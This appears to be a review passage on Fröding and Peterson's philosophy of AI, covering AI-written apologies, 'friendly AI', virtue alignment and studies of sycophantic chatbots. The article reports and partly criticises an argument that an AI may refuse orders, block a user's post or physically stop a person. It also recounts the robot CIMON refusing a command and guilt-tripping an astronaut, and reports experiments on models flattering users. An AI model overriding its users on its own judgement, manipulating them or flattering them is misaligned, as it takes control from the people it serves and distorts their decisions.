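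Their 2013 article, listed by KTH as *Why computer games can be essential for human flourishing*, is more positive about time spent on a screen. It is compatible with their objection to virtual friendship a year earlier, which was that people online may love someone they do not really know. A woman who enjoys solving puzzles in a computer game is not mistaken about anyone, and she can play well or badly, with or without patience. The objection applies only if she starts to think of the stranger she plays with as a close friend.

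### Apologies and love letters written by AI

Fröding and Peterson's latest joint article is a comment on the philosopher Davide Battisti, who asks what is wrong with letting AI speak for you in a relationship. The AI here mediates between two people who already have a relationship, rather than being a friend or partner itself.

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, quarrelling by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the replies it generates and sends them to her. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could. Kia is persuaded and the quarrel ends. Many people will feel that Jamie has done something wrong, but it is not obvious what.

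Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have been secretive, but Kia could still be unhappy if Jamie had told her about ChatGPT. Jamie may have been lazy, but some people apologise well with hardly any effort, and nobody blames them. Jamie may not care enough about the relationship, but perhaps Jamie used ChatGPT for fear of saying the wrong thing and losing Kia.

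Battisti starts his own explanation by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. If he has promised to mow the lawn and is bad at it, he can pay a gardener, because all that matters is that someone mows it. If his partner's sister has died, he cannot pay a psychologist to console his partner for him, even if the psychologist would do it better, because she wants comfort from him. He thinks apologising to a partner is also something people must do themselves.

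He calls the standard for such acts second-person authenticity, because the other person in the relationship assesses it. To meet it, a person must perform the act themselves, including the thinking and feeling it takes. The act must also fit their practical identity, by which he means the patterns of thought and behaviour that their partner has come to know. When a usually sober man gets drunk and makes crude jokes, the jokes are his own, but his partner may rightly say that this is not like him.

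Battisti prefers this to the more familiar idea of being true to oneself. It is doubtful that people have a "true self", and if they do, their partners have no access to it and so can hardly demand that they live up to it. His standard also allows people to change. A shy man who takes acting classes and slowly becomes more outgoing is still recognisably himself.

Jamie's messages may fail on both counts. Jamie could not have written them, so they do not sound like the person Kia knows. If Jamie uploaded all the couple's old conversations so that ChatGPT could imitate Jamie's style, the apology would sound right, but Jamie would still not have worked out what to say.

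One objection is that people have always asked their friends for help with such messages. Battisti accepts the comparison but holds that a friend's help is not always harmless. A friend or ChatGPT may ask Jamie questions until Jamie understands the quarrel, but it is a problem if either one dictates the apology. AI makes this problem more common because it is always available and unlikely to refuse.

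The philosopher Andrea Lavazza is not convinced that the apology has to be Jamie's alone. In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us* (2025), he argues that AI can support a relationship if people use it reflectively, as a co-author. By rewriting the prompt several times and editing the result, Jamie might find words that were missing before.

In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) answers that Kia would be unable to tell which parts of the apology came from Jamie. She might reasonably wait and see whether Jamie learns to apologise without help. Battisti does not object to using AI to translate a message, correct typing errors or check whether a sentence could be misunderstood.

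Some evidence suggests that people share Battisti's unease. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes research in which people judged those who used AI for personal messages to be less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They did so even when the writing was good and the users were open about the AI. This supports Battisti's view that secrecy is not the whole problem, but the complaint about laziness suggests that effort matters more to people than he allows. The research can show only how people react now, not whether their reactions are justified.

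That matters for Battisti's argument, because he says what partners must do in person depends on what they can reasonably expect of each other. If most couples came to expect help from AI with their apologies, Jamie might no longer owe Kia an unaided one. Battisti could reply that they would have lost something valuable, but he would need a reason that does not depend on their expectations.

Fröding and Peterson's comment appeared in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, in 2025. Its title, in the KTH list, asks whether a partner's own clunky love letter is worth less than an eloquent one written by AI. Battisti's talk of obligations applies less well to love letters than to apologies, because Jamie owes Kia an apology after a quarrel but probably does not owe her a love letter. But love letters are a very good example of his more basic idea, that the value of some acts depends on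 who performs them.

The 2012 argument about online friends suggests a different reason to prefer the clunky letter. If Kia thinks the eloquence is Jamie's own, she loves Jamie partly for a sensitivity that Jamie may not have. This reason no longer applies if Jamie tells her about the AI, but Battisti's still does, because Jamie has left it to ChatGPT to work out what to say to her.

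## Friendly AI: why machines should imitate friendship

In 2018 the German astronaut Alexander Gerst tried out a talking robot called CIMON on the International Space Station. The German branch of Airbus had designed it, using AI from IBM, to keep the crew company. Gerst asked for his favourite song, and CIMON played it but did not stop the music when he told it to. It accused him of being mean and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?" An improved version, CIMON-2, arrived in December 2019.

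Fröding and Peterson begin "Friendly AI" (online 2020, in print 2021) with these two robots. Almost everyone would agree that a robot companion should be friendlier than the first CIMON, but it is harder to say what makes a machine friendly. On their account, a friendly AI would also sometimes refuse orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "friendly AI" differently, for an AI of human or greater intelligence that poses no threat to humanity.

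### As-if friendship

Fröding and Peterson think that AI can be friendly without being a friend, much like the staff at your favourite coffee shop. Friendship requires reciprocity, which they consider beyond current and near-future AI, but an AI can imitate enough aspects of friendship to be useful. They call this imitation as-if friendship. The aspects it imitates include wishing the user well, helping her, showing empathy, being honest with her and sometimes putting her good first. The AI feels nothing, and the user should know that it is a machine and not feel friendship for it.

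Of Aristotle's three kinds of friendship, this borrows from the two lesser ones, based on pleasure and usefulness. Fröding and Peterson describe Ana, a piano teacher, whose friend Dr Mona lets her jump the queue at the emergency room. Ana gives her free piano lessons in return. If either stopped delivering, the friendship might well end. But some scholars think that such friendships can contain goodwill all the same, and Fröding and Peterson are sympathetic to this reading. (The patients still in the queue may take a dimmer view.)

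"Friendly AI" distinguishes three ways an AI can behave. A slave AI behaves as if it were a human's slave, a utility AI as if it were promoting the common good, and a social AI as if it were a particular person's friend. The paper counts utility and social AIs as friendly, and argues that developers should build these instead of slave AIs.

### Two arguments against slave AI

Their first argument comes from virtue ethics. A machine that tolerates any treatment gives people no practice in patience or respect, and may even encourage them to behave badly. A friendly AI would set boundaries, and more advanced versions might become role models.

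The other argument, about consequences, is that people who get used to ordering AIs about at home may start to treat other people the same way. Fröding and Peterson imagine someone chatting with an airline representative online, unsure whether it is a person or an AI. If he is used to treating AIs as slaves and guesses that this is one, he is likely to be rude and may end up mistreating a person.

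Neither argument involves a wrong done to the AI. Fröding and Peterson think it has no moral standing, so using it as a mere means is not wrong in itself.

The virtue argument needs the further premise that talking machines may take the place of people. Without it, the argument would apply equally to dishwashers, which also give no practice in patience, yet nobody thinks they corrupt their owners. Fröding and Peterson expect machines to replace people in this way, and if this happens, someone who used to practise patience with a slow bank clerk will have to practise it elsewhere. The argument about consequences is a prediction, which Fröding and Peterson support mainly by comparing AI with violent films and video games, whose effects are themselves disputed.

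### Why a friendly AI may disobey

Fröding and Peterson's account conflicts with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They find this too absolute, because friends care about truth and overall well-being as well as avoiding harm. If a drunk man tries to start his car, a friendly social AI would stop him even if that hurt him slightly.

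The example shows that the law is defective, though perhaps not in the way they suggest. Letting the man drive off would also break it, since he might be killed. Asimov's robot would be unable to choose, but a friend would see at once which harm matters more.

The second law requires robots to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first. A robot following it would help an authoritarian regime erase historical records or rig a foreign election if nobody came to harm, whereas a friendly AI would refuse. Fröding and Peterson also reject this law because it allows people to treat AIs as slaves. They do not object to the third law, which requires robots to protect themselves.

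This picture is attractive as long as the AI judges well. An AI that may disobey people and use force on them is dangerous if its judgement is poor, and the first CIMON also refused an order.

### The commuter and the liar

Fröding and Peterson give one example of each kind of friendly AI. A car owner is about to drive to work on a rainy morning. A utility AI tells him when the next bus leaves, how long it takes (perhaps less time than driving), how much money he would save and how the environment would benefit. He can ignore it, as he could ignore a neighbour who said the same. A slave AI would make his life as easy as possible, and they fear that this would make him indifferent to how his choices affect others.

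The nudge may well get him onto the bus, but whether it improves his character depends on why he goes. If he takes the bus because it is faster, he has learned a practical fact about travel, which does not make him a better person.

The other example is a person who often lies on social media. A social AI would flag a lie and possibly stop the post. It would also explain what is wrong with lying, offer training scenarios and practise with the person. Fröding and Peterson expect it to contradict, criticise and reprimand them when their development requires it.

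Blocking the post seems to be a mistake by Fröding and Peterson's own standards. Someone who cannot publish a lie gets no practice in choosing not to, so the explanation and the training help him become honest more than the block does. Fröding and Peterson acknowledge worries about privacy and autonomy, but reply only that nearly every new technology raises them and that developers must meet high ethical standards. Their later article on smart cities is stricter about autonomy.

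These examples are also in tension with their definition. Early in the article they say that a true friend would confront you about your drinking, but that someone who is merely friendly need not, and so a friendly AI need not either. Yet the social AI reprimands the liar and physically stops the drunk driver. The difference could be that the driver endangers other people and the liar deceives them, while the drinker mainly harms himself. But if the AI is supposed to help its user become virtuous, it has as much reason to address drinking as lying, because moderation is as much a virtue as honesty. The phrase "enough aspects of friendship" doesn't specify which aspects an AI should imitate, and Fröding and Peterson seem to choose differently from one example to the next.

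### Virtue alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour consistent with human values. Fröding and Peterson associate it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They think it requires too much at the outset, because someone has to identify the right values, get people to agree on them, resolve conflicts between them and turn the result into a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes.

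Their alternative is virtue alignment. People pick out examples of virtuous conduct, and developers use these as prototypes to train the AI. Computers are good at finding similarities in large amounts of data, so an AI could learn to behave like the examples without anyone writing a complete list of values. Fröding and Peterson conclude that the question about values becomes redundant, or at least secondary.

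It is still needed, because choosing the examples brings back many of the disputed values. Suppose a user writes that she will stop visiting her father, who belittles her. One judge thinks the virtuous reply supports her decision, and another thinks it urges patience. They disagree about how much loyalty matters compared with self-respect, which is the sort of conflict the method was meant to avoid. Still, both would reject a reply that mocked her. People can agree on many cases without agreeing on a theory, which is a practical advantage.

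Virtue alignment also differs less from value alignment than it seems to. Russell himself has proposed that machines learn what people want by observing their behaviour, and developers already train chatbots partly on human ratings of sample replies. Virtue alignment would change the criterion, asking raters to pick the reply a good person would give, which may not be the one they enjoy most.

### Li's objections

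Oliver Li, whose research Uppsala University supported, published a critique in 2021. Li agrees that friendly AI is a reasonable goal but raises four problems, all concerning human moral development. The critique mistakenly attributes the first CIMON's unfriendly behaviour to CIMON-2.

One of Li's objections is that Fröding and Peterson ignore the character people already have. Li argues that a submissive machine will not make a kind, stable adult nasty, and that a friendly machine will not improve a vicious one. One answer, from the original article, is that people must exercise their virtues to keep them. Most adults also fall between Li's two cases, and their character can still get better or worse.

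Li then considers people whose character is still forming, especially children. A child who realises that her robot carer has no feelings may learn to misbehave towards it, however friendly it is. Children also need emotional attachment, and some experience of other people's unfriendliness, to develop well. Fröding and Peterson could reply that a friendly AI sets limits, so the child would at least learn that rudeness does not get her what she wants. But a child who stops being rude for that reason has not yet learned to care about anyone's feelings. Fröding and Peterson's examples also do not involve children.

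The third problem is that even friendly AI takes away opportunities to be good. Li observes that people in Sweden can open doors in public buildings by pressing a button, so there is little occasion to hold one open for someone who needs help. If machines looked after children and the elderly, people would lose far more important chances to practise being good. Fröding and Peterson think it plausible that machines will replace many human contacts, and argue that friendly machines would then be better than submissive ones. Their argument doesn't address how many machines to build, so this seems to be Li's best objection.

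Finally, Li thinks it matters whether people believe that the AI has a mind, because they may ignore moral advice from something they regard as a mere machine. Fröding and Peterson hold that the AI's behaviour is enough to bring out a virtuous response, even when users know it is a machine, and this disagreement is better tested by experiments than by philosophical argument.

Fröding and Peterson do not appear to have published a reply. None of their later joint articles in KTH's list is one.

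### Could an AI be a friend after all?

Other critics think Fröding and Peterson concede too much when they deny that AI can be a friend. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) argue that friendship requires only mutual good intentions and mostly rewarding interactions, not feelings. In their example, Shelly and Sam both wish their friend Charlie well, but when Charlie is bereaved, Shelly is too upset to help, while the less emotional Sam turns up. They also argue that it would be wrong to say that people with depersonalisation disorder have no friends, even though they may be unable to feel love.

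Weijers and Munn are persuasive up to this point, but less so when they claim that many people are already friends with Replika, a companion chatbot. They say that an AI has good intentions in the relevant sense if your good is among its goals, and that good ratings from users can count as rewarding for it. Someone who cannot feel love can still believe that her friend matters, but it is doubtful that a chatbot believes this. They also say that a con artist is not a friend, however pleasant his company, because of his motives. A chatbot whose maker profits from keeping users talking may be more like the con artist than they allow.

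Helen Ryland argued in 2021 that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already be friends with social robots to some degree. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) object that her view still requires mutual goodwill, and that designing a robot not to harm us does not show that it cares about us.

Their main argument is that you could not be a friend to a chatbot, even if it could care about you, because friends care about each other's good and a chatbot has no good of its own. Cyanide is bad for a camel whatever anyone wants, but sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want to drive it. A chatbot is like the car in this respect. When Replika's maker removed the chatbot's erotic role-play in 2023, users were distressed mostly about what they had lost, not on the chatbot's behalf.

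In a doctoral thesis at Leeds, *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) takes a position closer to Fröding and Peterson's. Hornsby argues that current robots don't meet the conditions of mutual love and mutual recognition, but that some relationships with them are "quasi-friendships", which appear to be friendships but aren't.

Fröding and Peterson can accept most of this, since they never claimed that AI could be a friend. Lott and Hasselberger pose a greater threat to their view when they argue that relationships with AI cannot form our character as deep friendships do, because a chatbot has no good of its own that would call for patience, forgiveness or sacrifice. But Lott and Hasselberger also imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that simulates a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. Fröding and Peterson could reply that if this could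 work, an AI can help people prepare for those who do have a good of their own, much as medical students practise on dummies.

### Does submissive AI change how people treat each other?

Experiments have begun to test these claims. Most study sycophancy, a form of submissive behaviour in which chatbots flatter users and agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

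In one of their experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot did not, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, they were 28% and 21% less willing. In letters to the other person, half the participants who had read or heard flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

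A warm, human-like tone made no difference to these judgements, so an AI can sound like a friend and still do the harm Fröding and Peterson expect of a slave-like AI. Flattery swayed people just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. This counts against Li's suggestion that people will disregard a mere machine, though they may find it easier to disregard criticism than praise.

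The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user's conduct, so the experiments cannot show whether flattery made people worse or criticism made them better. This hardly matters for Fröding and Peterson's proposal, because they want to replace flattery with criticism, but it matters more for their claim that submissive AI does damage.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The flattered group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent as much time with other people. They were also no less intellectually humble, which is about the closest these studies come to measuring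 an epistemic virtue. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Three weeks is a short time for anyone's character to deteriorate, but these results give the virtue argument little support so far.

Some evidence supports the prediction that habits of command will spread. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* and call this spread "norm leakage". In the closest test, by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 participants worked with the same AI model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations, and Gu and colleagues stress that nobody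 knows how long such effects last.

This supports Fröding and Peterson's worry but casts doubt on their remedy. People were harsher because they believed they were dealing with an AI, not because of how submissive it was, and Fröding and Peterson insist that users of a friendly AI should know it is a machine.

Machines that imitate friendship might even lead us to treat people worse. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill in which people who saw robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, became more willing to support inhumane working conditions, including replacing workers' meals with shakes. Kim and McGill think that seeing machines as more humanlike makes people seem more like machines. Robots with strikingly non-human abilities had the opposite effect.

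A company selling an AI that reprimanded its users would also have to compete with AIs that told users they were right. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one.

Gu and colleagues recommend an AI that is neutral in manner but not subservient, and that refuses to go along with demeaning treatment. Such an AI would still set boundaries and disagree with users, which the evidence on flattery supports, but it would not show affection, which Kim and McGill's experiments are evidence against. Fröding and Peterson could accept this change without giving up much, because the AI in their own example helps the liar by telling him that he is lying, and it could do that without seeming fond of him.
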